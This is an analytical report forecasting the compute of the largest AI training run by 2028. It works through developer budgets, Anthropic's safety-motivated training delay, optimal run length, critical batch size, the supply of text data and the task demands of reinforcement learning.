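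Anthropic published figures on its compute allocation in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. In the week of 13 to 20 July, safety work used about 6 per cent of its research and development compute, and research carried out by AI used about 12 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). These figures are of limited use for forecasting the record, because neither is the share used for a final training run. A single week is also too short, since a developer may devote a large part of its chips to one run for three months and then none for the next three.

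Rao has said that Anthropic keeps a minimum amount of compute for model development, even if this makes it harder to serve customers. That minimum covers research as a whole, so the company can still divide it among many experiments and smaller models.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, having improved it mainly through a larger pretraining run. Josh You of Epoch AI believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. GPT-5, released in August, used less training compute and did better on many tasks, including coding and search.

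Until around September 2024, developers typically used about 100 times more compute for pretraining than for all the training that followed (post-training). Researchers then found ways to use much more reinforcement learning in post-training to produce "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in many steps before answering. Tripling post-training compute now improved a model at least as much as tripling pretraining compute, and took far less additional compute because post-training was so small.

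In Epoch AI's round-number example, a model like GPT-4.5 might cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to train further. With the new methods, the same $2 million of later training could give equal performance after only $20 million of pretraining, cutting the total from $202 million to $22 million. Epoch AI bases the tenfold saving in pretraining on limited data and expects it to vary between tasks.

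Applying the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself could have produced an even better model, but each attempt at a task during reinforcement learning costs more with a larger model. The methods were also new, so OpenAI needed time to run many experiments and prepare tasks and data. Meanwhile, Anthropic was ahead in coding, and people had been expecting a model called GPT-5 since late 2023. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI therefore scaled up the later training of a smaller model as far as it could in the time it had. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve to customers, but Epoch AI is unsure how much that mattered.

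The saving could not last, because the later stage was growing so fast. By one estimate, developers could increase it tenfold every four months. If it started at $2 million and pretraining stayed at $20 million, it would match pretraining after four months and be ten times larger after eight. After that, tripling the later stage would nearly triple the cost of the whole run. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that this growth would slow within little more than a year and that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

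Astra came out a year later and set a new record, so the prediction was right. You had also told Transformer that he did not expect another pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP before 2027, and Epoch AI's estimate for all of Astra's training is slightly below that figure. The pause in OpenAI's scaling lasted one main release, or about 19 months from GPT-4.5 to Astra. The company's budget for research compute was nearly doubling during the pause, so a forecaster who looked only at the budget would have expected GPT-5 to set a record.

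### Better algorithms can shrink or enlarge a run

How a more efficient algorithm affects the size of a run depends on the developer's goal. If a new method gets the same performance from a tenth of the compute, a developer that only needs to match a rival's model can make its run ten times smaller. OpenAI made a similar choice in 2025, because it had to release a better model by a certain time.

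In the simple model above, by contrast, the new method leaves the best size unchanged. Each operation now achieves as much as ten did before, so the value becomes v × log₁₀(10C), which is the old value plus v. Because this gain is the same for a run of any size, the next operation adds as much value as it did before, and the developer gets a better AI system for the same money.

Efficiency gains make the best run larger if returns diminish more slowly. If value rises with the square root of effective compute, for example, a tenfold gain in efficiency makes the best run ten times larger. Returns could diminish more slowly if more capable models opened up new markets, such as by taking on whole projects instead of short tasks. You and Bye suggest that coding agents became capable enough to do this in late 2025, when Anthropic released Opus 4.5, and that this may explain the jump in revenue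 that followed.

Efficiency also changes how useful chips are for inference. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power handled about 1.8 times as much work. If demand had stayed constant, developers could have moved more than 40 per cent of their inference chips to training. But Epoch AI also found in May 2026 that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply, which gives developers a reason to keep those chips on inference.

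An efficiency gain can either speed up or slow growth in the record for training compute. The evidence from 2025 suggests that a new method that needs little compute first makes runs smaller, and that growth resumes once developers have used up the easy gains. If another such method appears before 2028, the record could stay where it is for a year or more, even if budgets keep growing.

### How large a run would developers pay for in 2028?

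Budgets and shares together give a limit on demand, which can be compared with the limit on supply. The table starts from OpenAI's budget of $50 billion for 2026 and shows it doubling or tripling each year. It uses three shares for the largest run: 0.9 per cent, which continues the recent decline; 1.6 per cent, the share calculated for Astra; and 5 per cent, a possible share for GPT-4.5. A dollar buys about 2.0 × 10^18 operations in 2028 on the same assumptions as before.

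| Yearly growth in budget | Budget in 2028 | Run at 0.9% (FLOP) | Run at 1.6% (FLOP) | Run at 5% (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | $200 billion | 3.7 × 10^27 | 6.5 × 10^27 | 2.0 × 10^28 |
| 3-fold | $450 billion | 8.2 × 10^27 | 1.5 × 10^28 | 4.6 × 10^28 |

The central estimate is about 1 × 10^28 FLOP, or 116 million petaFLOP/s-days, which lies between the two results for Astra's share. This is slightly below the 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP that Hyperion could supply, so demand and supply are about equally likely to be the tighter limit. The range for demand is much wider than the range for supply, because a developer can change the share it gives to one run within a few weeks without anyone outside the company knowing.

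The largest site, Hyperion, belongs to Meta, which earns most of its money from advertising, so it can pay for a large run without much revenue from the model itself. Outside estimates in mid-2025 had about half of Meta's chips choosing the posts and adverts its users see and the other half working on frontier AI, but Meta has since given frontier AI a higher priority. It has also promised its AI researchers industry-leading amounts of compute, which makes a record attempt by Meta more plausible than its AI sales would suggest.

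### Decisions to wait

A developer can also delay a run it can afford. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters, that no security incident prompted the delay, and that the company would wait longer if necessary.

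As part of the delay, Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* (IANS, 2026) reports that the company postponed some product launches too, which can affect the record because a model counts from its announcement. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

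Amodei (2026) wants other companies to slow down as well. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would limit how fast AI can improve itself. The plan includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one, and would let governments block risky training. It doesn't include a general pause, which Amodei considers neither feasible nor desirable.

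Commercial pressure makes long voluntary delays unlikely. Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Mowshowitz took Anthropic's October share prospectus to mean that the company would not slow down alone, beyond accepting the evaluators. Anthropic did slow down alone a month later, but for weeks rather than a year.

How much a delay changes a forecast depends on how close the deadline is. Suppose an announcement from Anthropic's run was originally expected in mid-July 2027, with a standard deviation of two months. The chance of an announcement before June 2027, the deadline for the forecasting question about 10^27 FLOP, was then about 24 per cent. A six-week delay lowers it to 8 per cent. For a deadline at the end of 2027, the same delay lowers the chance only from over 99 per cent to 98 per cent.

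These probabilities cover only whether the model appears. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took no more than 10^26 FLOP, so the next one would need about ten times as much to pass the threshold. If a forecaster gives an increase of that size a one in five chance, the delay lowers the probability that Anthropic passes the threshold in time from about 5 per cent to under 2 per cent. The effect on the question as a whole is smaller, because another developer may pass the threshold first.

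If every leading developer were delayed once by six weeks, the whole trend would shift. With the record growing 3.0-fold a year, the record expected at a later deadline would be about 12 per cent lower. If each of the 2.6 new records expected by the end of 2028 brought a further delay of 60 to 90 days, and these delays added up, the expected record would be 37 to 51 per cent lower. The proposed law would probably have a smaller effect, because developers could continue ordinary training while they waited to use the new model.

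The loss can be larger when one big run falls close to the deadline. If Hyperion opened six months late and its 100-day run ended in October 2028, a further 90 days before the announcement would push it into January 2029. If the record until then were 5 × 10^27 FLOP, roughly what Colossus 2 could supply, the answer for the end of 2028 would be 5 × 10^27 instead of 1.3 × 10^28. A forecaster should add any known delay to the announcement date of the run it affects, and lower the growth rate only for delays that are likely to recur.

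## How long can a single run last?

Running the same chips for twice as long doubles a run's compute. Hyperion, the Meta site the 2028 supply estimate is based on, could provide 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days and 3.8 × 10^28 FLOP in 300 days. But chips and algorithms improve and budgets grow during a run, and a rival that starts later can use these gains from its first day.

In 1999, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues worked out a light-hearted version of this trade-off in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*. If the computing power that a fixed sum buys doubles every 18 months, anyone facing a calculation of more than 26 months should wait and buy a better computer. The best plan for a 41-month job is to wait a year and then buy a machine that finishes it in 26 months, about three months sooner than starting immediately.

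### The best length for a run

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, applied the same reasoning to AI. In their simplest case, a developer must finish a model by a fixed date and buys all its chips when the run starts. Let T be the length of the run in years, and let g be the yearly rate at which the available effective computing power grows, counting better algorithms as well as better chips. A developer that starts T years before the deadline gets only exp(−gT) times the power it could have on the deadline itself, but uses it for T years:

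effective compute ∝ T × exp(−gT)

The slope of this curve is exp(−gT) × (1 − gT). It is positive while T is shorter than 1/g and negative afterwards, so the best length is T = 1/g.

The rate g is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. If only price-performance improves, by a factor of 1.35 a year, g is 0.30 and the best run lasts 3.3 years. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, the combined factor is 4.05, g is 1.40 and the best run lasts 8.6 months. Epoch AI used these two growth rates in a 2025 update and gave a 90 per cent interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months for the length of the best run.

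A later run can overtake an earlier one. If a two-year run and an 8.6-month run end on the same day, the shorter run starts 15.4 months later, when the same money buys six times as much effective computing power. It lasts only 36 per cent as long but ends with more than twice the effective compute.

The table extends the comparison to other run lengths, with the budget and deadline fixed. The last column counts operations without adjusting for better algorithms.

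| Length of run | Effective compute (best = 1) | FLOP (8.6-month run = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 6 months | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| 8.6 months | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 12 months | 0.94 | 1.28 |
| 24 months | 0.46 | 1.90 |

A developer that trains for six months instead of 8.6 uses 25 per cent fewer operations but loses only 6 per cent of its effective compute. A small commercial reason to finish early can therefore lower the record substantially. A run that is far too long could also set the record, because its operations keep adding up after the model has fallen behind, though the developer would gain little else from it.

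Sevilla and colleagues' results range from 6.5 months to 3.6 years. The longest figure allows only for better hardware. Adding better algorithms cuts it to 1.2 years, and adding growing budgets as well cuts it to 6.5 months, because a developer that waits also has more money to spend. The article's conclusion still gives the lower end as 2.5 months, a figure apparently left over from before a correction in 2023.

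The researchers expect most of these figures to be too high. They used an estimate of algorithmic progress from image classifiers, and language models have probably improved faster. Uncertainty also favours shorter runs, since a developer that can't predict the next year has reason not to commit its chips to a long run.

### How long runs have been

Epoch AI measured training time for 38 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest when it came out. It grew about 1.4-fold a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.3-fold to 1.5-fold. At that pace, training time would reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

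Individual record holders don't follow the trend closely. According to leaked data, GPT-4's run lasted 90 to 100 days, whereas the trend implies about two months. For GPT-6 Astra, announced in September 2026, the trend implies almost seven months. If all 100,000 of Astra's GPUs had worked on it for that long, Epoch AI's compute estimate would imply utilisation of only about 21 per cent, near the bottom of the plausible range. Astra more likely trained for less time than the trend implies, or used fewer chips for part of the run.

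The number of days also depends on whether a forecaster counts computing time, which is used to calculate compute, or calendar time, which determines whether the run finishes by the deadline. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI Five's run lasted ten calendar months but contained only 180 days of training, because the team restarted it or went back to earlier versions many times. Hardware failures also interrupt runs. Meta reported that it could not train its OPT language model for more than a day or two at a stretch on a cluster of 128 servers.

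### What happens when runs stop getting longer

Training compute has grown partly because runs have become longer, so its growth will slow when runs reach their maximum length unless something else speeds up. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* found in 2025 that the training compute of the largest language models had grown 4.8-fold a year since 2020. The computing power used to train them had grown only about 2.4-fold a year, close to the 2.3-fold annual growth in the world's stock of Nvidia chips.

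Run length explains some of the difference, since 2.4 × 1.4 is about 3.4. Higher utilisation may explain a little more, as Epoch AI found that utilisation rose about 1.1-fold a year in a sample of 22 models. The rest may come from gaps in the data, because Epoch AI had both compute and duration for only 19 of the 42 models in its 2025 sample.

To estimate how fast training compute would grow if runs stopped getting longer, a forecaster can divide the growth in compute by the growth in run length. For models since 2020, that gives 4.8 ÷ 1.4, or 3.4-fold a year. Epoch AI got a similar result by calculating how much compute each model's hardware could have delivered in exactly one year. That amount grew 3.2-fold a year (interval 2.3-fold to 4.3-fold).

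| Models compared | Yearly growth in compute | Yearly growth in run length | Growth without longer runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five largest language models, since 2020 | 4.8 | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| Ten largest models, since 2018 | 4.2 | 1.53 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 to Astra, if Astra trained for 110 days | 3.0 | 1.04 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4 to Astra, if Astra trained for 180 days | 3.0 | 1.20 | 2.5 |

If run length stops growing in May 2027, a forecast that extends the 4.8-fold trend to the end of 2028 will be about 1.7 times too high. Longer runs contributed little to the 3.0-fold growth in the record since GPT-4, so a forecast that uses that rate needs a much smaller correction, and dividing 3.0 by 1.4 would overcorrect.

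Developers could also make up the loss by using more hardware. The largest single site has been growing 3.3-fold a year, faster than the computing power used in training, so a developer could keep up the pace for a few years by giving one run a larger share of its chips.

### Does the argument describe what developers do?

Developers keep their chips after a training run and use them to serve customers or train the next model, but the simple model assumes they buy chips for one run. New chips also arrive in steps, a year or more apart, so waiting three months often brings no better hardware. Nobody can rent Hyperion's computing power for a week at short notice, and each training step takes a minimum time however many chips share the work. Without these limits, the best plan would be to wait until just before the deadline and train very briefly on an enormous cluster.

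Developers can also add chips during a run, which Epoch AI believes is feasible with some engineering effort. They then don't need to wait for a bigger budget, because they can spend new money on the run as it comes in. But if the training method stays fixed from the first day, the added chips run an outdated method. For this case, Sevilla and colleagues' equation gives a maximum run length of 10.2 months with their original growth rates. If each year algorithms improve threefold, price-performance improves 1.35-fold and the cost of the largest run grows 2.3-fold, the equation gives about seven months.

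The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the method stays fixed, and OpenAI Five is the best-documented exception. The team changed the model, the training settings or the version of the game about every two weeks. It edited the trained network so that the new version played as well as the old one, then continued training instead of starting again. OpenAI called this surgery and did it more than twenty times. One change came eight days before the match against the world champions, far too late to train a new model.

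OpenAI then tested whether a fresh start would have been better. It trained a second model, Rerun, using the final design and settings from the beginning. Rerun took two months and 150 petaFLOP/s-days, about a fifth of the 770 that OpenAI Five had used, and won more than 98 per cent of its games against the original. As the theory predicts, the later run overtook the earlier one. But OpenAI could not have started with Rerun, because it worked out the final design during the first run, which lasted ten months. Berner and colleagues calculated that training from scratch after each major change would have taken 40 months.

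Large language models now offer a simpler way to use new methods late in a run, because a developer can apply the latest reinforcement learning methods after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. An older base model can therefore stay useful for longer than the simple argument implies, and all the training it receives adds to its total compute.

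The reinforcement learning stage has no natural end, so the developer decides when to release the model. xAI finished pretraining a model with 1.5 trillion parameters in May 2026. Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla* describes staff at the two companies testing the resulting model while reinforcement learning was still improving it. IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.6训练进入最后阶段，2万亿参数模型下周完成初步训练* (2026) reports that by mid-July xAI was a week from completing the initial training of a successor with 2 trillion parameters. With a replacement so close, training the older model for a few more months would have had little value.

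xAI's largest models have taken longer. In April its owner, Elon Musk, said that Colossus 2 was training seven models at once, including ones with 6 trillion and 10 trillion parameters. Grok 5 was due in the first quarter of 2026, but in November Musk expected it to take another two or three months, according to 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026). If one of those two models becomes Grok 5, it will have taken at least nine months from training to release. That doesn't mean nine months of continuous training, since xAI also spent six to eight months rewriting its training software.

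### Faster progress makes long runs less attractive

The 8.6-month limit assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but there are signs of faster progress in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's base models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported an independent group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

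Neither figure gives g directly, because loss can fall with more compute as well as better algorithms, and "twice as quickly" could mean several things. If the phrase means that a threefold gain in efficiency now takes six months instead of a year, algorithms would improve ninefold a year, g would be 2.5 and the best run would last only 4.8 months.

A single advance can also make a long run obsolete. In September 2026 the start-up Magic matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model with public parameters, using about 50 times less compute. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) puts the cost at roughly $0.5 million. The comparison is with public models, and the largest developers may already have many of the same improvements. Still, a developer halfway through a year-long run would have to consider starting again if it learned of a method even five times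 more efficient.

### The range for 2028

A reasonable central estimate for the record run in 2028 is 150 days of computing, with a 90 per cent range of 90 to 270 days. The central estimate is close to the best length if algorithms improve ninefold a year, and is within the 110 to 180 days assumed for Astra. The lower end of the range is about the length of GPT-4's run, and would suit a developer that expects algorithms to keep improving very quickly. The upper end is slightly above the 8.6-month limit, to allow for chips added during the run and a long reinforcement learning stage.

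At Hyperion, runs of these lengths would use 1.2 × 10^28, 1.9 × 10^28 and 3.5 × 10^28 FLOP. The longest would fit into 2028 only if the site opened on time, since a July start would leave less than six months before the deadline. A lack of money could also end the run early, because the central estimate of demand is 1 × 10^28 FLOP, which the whole site would use in only about 78 days.

Extra training time is more valuable if the new sites open late. A site the size of Colossus 2 could provide about 5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. A developer without access to a larger site could still reach the central estimate of demand, 1 × 10^28 FLOP, by training for about 195 days.

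## How much data can be processed at once, and is there enough of it?

Developers usually spread a training run over many chips by data parallelism. Each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own part of the batch. The copies then average their results and all make the same update, which keeps them identical. The number of useful copies depends on how much data a model can learn from in one update, and the run can continue only while the developer has enough data to supply the copies.

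### Why a larger batch helps, up to a point

Each adjustment follows a gradient, a list of how the error would change if each parameter changed slightly. A gradient computed from a few examples partly reflects their peculiarities. Averaging over more examples cancels these out, so each adjustment can safely be larger. Once the average is nearly exact, further examples barely improve it.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, locate that point with a statistic called the gradient noise scale. Its simplest form is:

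noise scale = variance of the gradient between examples ÷ squared length of the average gradient

With the best step size, one adjustment reduces the error by:

largest possible reduction ÷ (1 + noise scale ÷ batch size)

A batch one tenth the size of the noise scale achieves 9 per cent of the largest possible reduction. A batch equal to the noise scale achieves 50 per cent, and a batch ten times the noise scale achieves 91 per cent. The first tenfold increase in batch size multiplies the reduction by 5.5, and the second by only 1.8.

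Over a whole run, this becomes a trade-off between the number of adjustments, S, and the number of examples, E, needed to reach a given performance:

(S ÷ S_min − 1) × (E ÷ E_min − 1) = 1

S_min is the fewest adjustments that could be enough to train the model, however large the batch, and E_min is the fewest examples. The critical batch size is E_min ÷ S_min. If a model needs at least 100,000 adjustments and at least 100 billion tokens, its critical batch size is one million tokens.

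| Batch (tokens) | Adjustments | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.1 million | 110 billion |
| 200,000 | 600,000 | 120 billion |
| 1 million (critical) | 200,000 | 200 billion |
| 10 million | 110,000 | 1.1 trillion |

At the critical batch size, the number of adjustments and the number of tokens are both double their minimum, so each bracket equals 1. A batch ten times larger needs 45 per cent fewer adjustments but 5.5 times as many tokens.

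Compute is proportional to the number of training tokens, so a run at the critical batch size uses nearly twice the FLOP of a small-batch run that produces an equally good model. A developer who wants to finish training sooner can therefore set a compute record without getting a better model.

McCandlish and colleagues tested the theory on eight tasks, and the noise scale predicted the largest useful batch to within about an order of magnitude. That batch ranged from tens of thousands of images for an image classifier to millions of time steps for the program that played Dota 2.

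### How the critical batch size grows

The critical batch size grows during training. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured it in OLMo, a family of language models with public training data. They trained saved versions of models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters for another 2 billion tokens at each of several batch sizes, and looked for the largest batch that did not noticeably worsen the loss. The critical size started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at around 17 million tokens (4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each). The noise scale underestimated it by several orders of magnitude, perhaps because the theory behind it assumes a simpler training method than language models use.

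A developer can exploit this growth by starting with small batches and enlarging them later. Merrill and colleagues trained a model on 608 billion tokens, doubling the batch size twice. This model reached a slightly lower loss than one trained with the small batch throughout, and it needed 43 per cent fewer adjustments.

More training data also raises the critical batch size, while a larger model hardly does. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They defined the critical batch size as the one that needs 20 per cent more data than the most efficient batch size. With data fixed at 3 billion tokens, making the model ten times larger multiplied the critical size by only about 1.2, whereas each tenfold increase in data for a fixed model roughly tripled it.

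Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, found almost the same growth rate using about 400 models, a different dataset and a different training schedule. They used the original definition of the critical size, which is the size at which a run needs twice the minimum data, so their values are about five times larger than Zhang and colleagues' for the same model.

An older experiment supports their formula. For BERT, a 2018 language model, the formula gives a critical batch of about 12 million tokens when the model is trained on 85 billion tokens. A team that later retrained BERT on that much data cut training from three days to 76 minutes with batches of up to 4 million tokens. It got no further speedup when it doubled the number of text sequences per batch to reach 16.8 million tokens.

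Newer training methods may tolerate larger batches. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), models trained on 10.4 billion tokens reached almost the same loss with batches of 256,000 and 2 million tokens. Bergsma and colleagues' formula implies that the larger batch should have needed about 40 per cent more data to match the smaller one. With the same amount of data, the difference in loss would normally be much bigger than the one observed.

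The trade-off equation is wrong for very small batches. It implies that a batch of one example uses data best, but in practice loss gets worse below a certain batch size. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, therefore fitted a formula to 246 results from earlier training runs, with separate terms for model size, batch size and number of adjustments. According to this formula, the optimal batch size, which gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of data, grows 3.7-fold for every tenfold increase in data.

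By these formulas, a 100-day run at Hyperion in 2028, with 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP, would use about 200 trillion tokens at the common ratio of 20 tokens per parameter.

| Formula | Batch it describes | Batch at 200 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Needs 20% more data | 120 million |
| Bergsma and colleagues | Needs 20% more data | 78 million |
| Bergsma and colleagues | Needs twice the data | 390 million |
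| Bergsma and colleagues | Lowest loss | 19 million |
| Schaipp | Lowest loss | 83 million |

The extrapolation is long, since 200 trillion tokens is more than 300 times the largest dataset that Bergsma and colleagues used. A formula from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which Schaipp lists for comparison, gives an optimal batch of about 590 million tokens. This is larger than Bergsma and colleagues' critical size, so at least one of the two estimates must be wrong at this scale.

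A batch of 80 million tokens is a sensible middle value. It contains about 20,000 documents of 4,096 tokens, so 20,000 copies of the model could process one document each. Hyperion's 3.7 million H100-equivalents would provide about 185 for each copy. The model would have about 10 trillion parameters, far too many for one chip, so the developer would have to split each copy over many chips anyway. The run would need 2.5 million adjustments to the model's weights, which leaves 3.5 seconds for each.

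If the critical size instead stays at the 17 million tokens that Merrill and colleagues measured, the site could use only about 4,100 copies of the model, each on 900 H100-equivalents, and would have 0.7 seconds per adjustment. Batch size alone would not rule out such a run, but a smaller batch requires splitting the model more finely and using faster networks.

### How much text is there?

Estimates of the supply of text have risen sharply. *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) forecast that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026. A revision, *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), estimated the effective stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

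Two findings by other researchers account for most of the change. The estimate rose about fivefold because carefully filtered web text can train better models than curated collections of books and papers. It rose by another factor of two to five because models can learn from the same text several times.

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that Google's index holds 250 billion pages. At 7,000 bytes of text per page and 4 bytes per token, that is about 440 trillion tokens, and their full simulation gives a median of 510 trillion. They judge that developers can use between 10 and 40 per cent of web text, after removing duplicates, without making the model much worse. If a developer keeps a fifth of the 510 trillion tokens, and training on them repeatedly is as useful as having three times as many, the result is equivalent to about 300 trillion tokens.

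Villalobos and colleagues assume that the stock grows by only 0 to 10 per cent a year, while Epoch AI estimates that language datasets have been growing 3.7-fold a year. The largest dataset with a published size in 2024 had about 15 trillion tokens. At 3.7-fold annual growth, a single dataset would have reached 300 trillion tokens by about August 2026, but developers no longer publish enough information to check this.

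### From tokens to a compute ceiling

A 2022 study by DeepMind found that a model gets the lowest loss for its compute with about 20 tokens per parameter. With tokens ÷ 20 in place of the number of parameters, the formula for training compute becomes:

compute = 6 × (tokens ÷ 20) × tokens = 0.3 × tokens²

With 3 × 10^14 tokens, this gives 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP, or about 310 million petaFLOP/s-days. Because the number of tokens is squared, the tenfold range in the estimated stock becomes a hundredfold range in compute.

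| Text | Tokens per parameter | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion tokens, read once | 20 | 3.0 × 10^27 |
| 100 trillion tokens, read four times | 20 | 4.8 × 10^28 |
| 300 trillion effective tokens | 20 | 2.7 × 10^28 |
| 300 trillion effective tokens | 100 | 5.4 × 10^27 |
| 300 trillion effective tokens | 5 | 1.1 × 10^29 |
| 1,000 trillion effective tokens | 20 | 3.0 × 10^29 |

Villalobos and colleagues put their own ceiling at 5 × 10^28 FLOP, because they project that the effective stock will be about 400 trillion tokens when developers use it up. Their median date for that is 2028.

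The effective stock of 300 trillion tokens already accounts for repetition. Multiplying it by four to allow for four passes would give 4.3 × 10^29 FLOP, which is 16 times too high. The factor of four applies only to the filtered text, which is about 100 trillion tokens in the example above.

Many developers train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run for customers. Meta's Llama 3 70B, released in 2024, used about ten times that ratio. At Llama's ratio, 300 trillion tokens are enough for a run of only 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP, about three times GPT-6 Astra's total. A high ratio uses up the text sooner, but Bergsma and colleagues point out that it also makes a run easier to spread over many chips, because more data raises the critical batch size.

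A developer short of text can enlarge the model without adding data. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that the gains from this level off after the equivalent of up to two more orders of magnitude of balanced scaling. A training run can therefore exceed the 2.7 × 10^28 figure, but extra compute brings smaller returns beyond that point. A shortage of text limits the record only by making larger runs less worthwhile.

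### Repeating text and finding more

The easiest way to stretch a limited dataset is to train on it more than once. According to Villalobos and colleagues, experiments by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues in 2023 found that repeating data could make up for the loss of as much as 75 per cent of a text dataset, which corresponds to four passes over the remaining quarter. The model learns less from each further pass, though every pass counts in full towards training compute. Muennighoff and colleagues estimated that repetition could make a dataset worth at most 3 to 15 times its size. Villalobos and colleagues capped the gain at five times because the higher figures would need a very wasteful number of passes.

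Private text is plentiful but hard to use. Messages and posts on closed platforms could bring the total to about 3,000 trillion tokens before filtering, which would delay a shortage by about a year and a half. But training on them would violate users' privacy, and competing companies hold them. Paying people to write more is prohibitively expensive. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

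Images and video could add a moderate amount of data. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that the internet holds about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. If each image or second is worth 22 text tokens, that adds roughly 400 trillion tokens to the 500 trillion on the indexed web. Epoch AI says this would allow runs ten times larger than text alone, but by the squared formula, an increase from 500 trillion to 900 trillion tokens raises the ceiling only 3.2-fold. It is also unclear how much learning from pictures improves a model's language skills.

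Epoch AI estimates that text, images, video and audio could together provide 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion effective tokens by 2030, enough for training runs of 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. The top of the range depends on several generous assumptions at once. In its illustration, the stock of text and visual data starts at 6,000 trillion tokens, doubles by 2030, loses 80 per cent to filtering and is then used ten times in training, with each repeat worth as much as new data. Muennighoff and colleagues' results make the last assumption hard to accept.

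### Text written by models

Models already produce text on the scale of the web. OpenAI's models reportedly generated 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. Training on such synthetic data works best in areas like mathematics and coding, where checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. Developers can generate many solutions and use a program to select the correct ones. The evidence is mixed for other kinds of writing. Models trained repeatedly on their own output can produce more uniform and less realistic text, although mixing in human text reduces the problem.

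Making good synthetic data also takes compute. Suppose a developer wants to train a model with ten times the compute of an existing one. Epoch AI estimates that the existing model can write text of the required quality if it reasons step by step, using ten times its normal compute per token. Generating each token then takes 2 × 10 = 20 operations per parameter of the existing model. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, the new model has about 3.2 times as many parameters, so training on each token takes 6 × 3.2 ≈ 19 operations per parameter of the existing model. Generating the data therefore takes about as much compute as training on it, even if the developer discards none of it.

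If the count excludes the compute the older model used to generate synthetic data, the new model's recorded compute is only about half of what the developer used. On a fixed number of chips, a run using only synthetic data would be about half the size of one using human text.

### Reinforcement learning makes its own data

In the reinforcement learning stage, thousands of copies of a model can attempt tasks at once. McCandlish and colleagues expected useful batches to be larger in reinforcement learning than in other kinds of training, because luck affects the results and it is hard to tell which action earned the reward. Their Dota 2 program learned from tens of thousands of games running in parallel.

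Tasks then become scarce instead of text. Suppose a developer devotes half of Hyperion's 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP to reinforcement learning for a model with 1 trillion active parameters, and each attempt at a task is 100,000 tokens long. Generating a token and learning from it take eight operations per active parameter, so one attempt uses 8 × 10^17 FLOP and the reinforcement learning budget is enough for about 8 billion attempts. If the model works on each task ten times, making 64 attempts each time, the developer needs about 13 million different tasks.

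Longer attempts reduce the number of tasks needed but slow down learning. With attempts of a million tokens, 1.3 million tasks would be enough, but at 100 tokens per second each attempt would last almost three hours. If every attempt in a round had to finish before the model was updated, only about 860 rounds would fit into 100 days, compared with about 8,600 for the shorter attempts. Starting new attempts before the slow ones finish would save time, but the model would then learn partly from attempts by its older versions.

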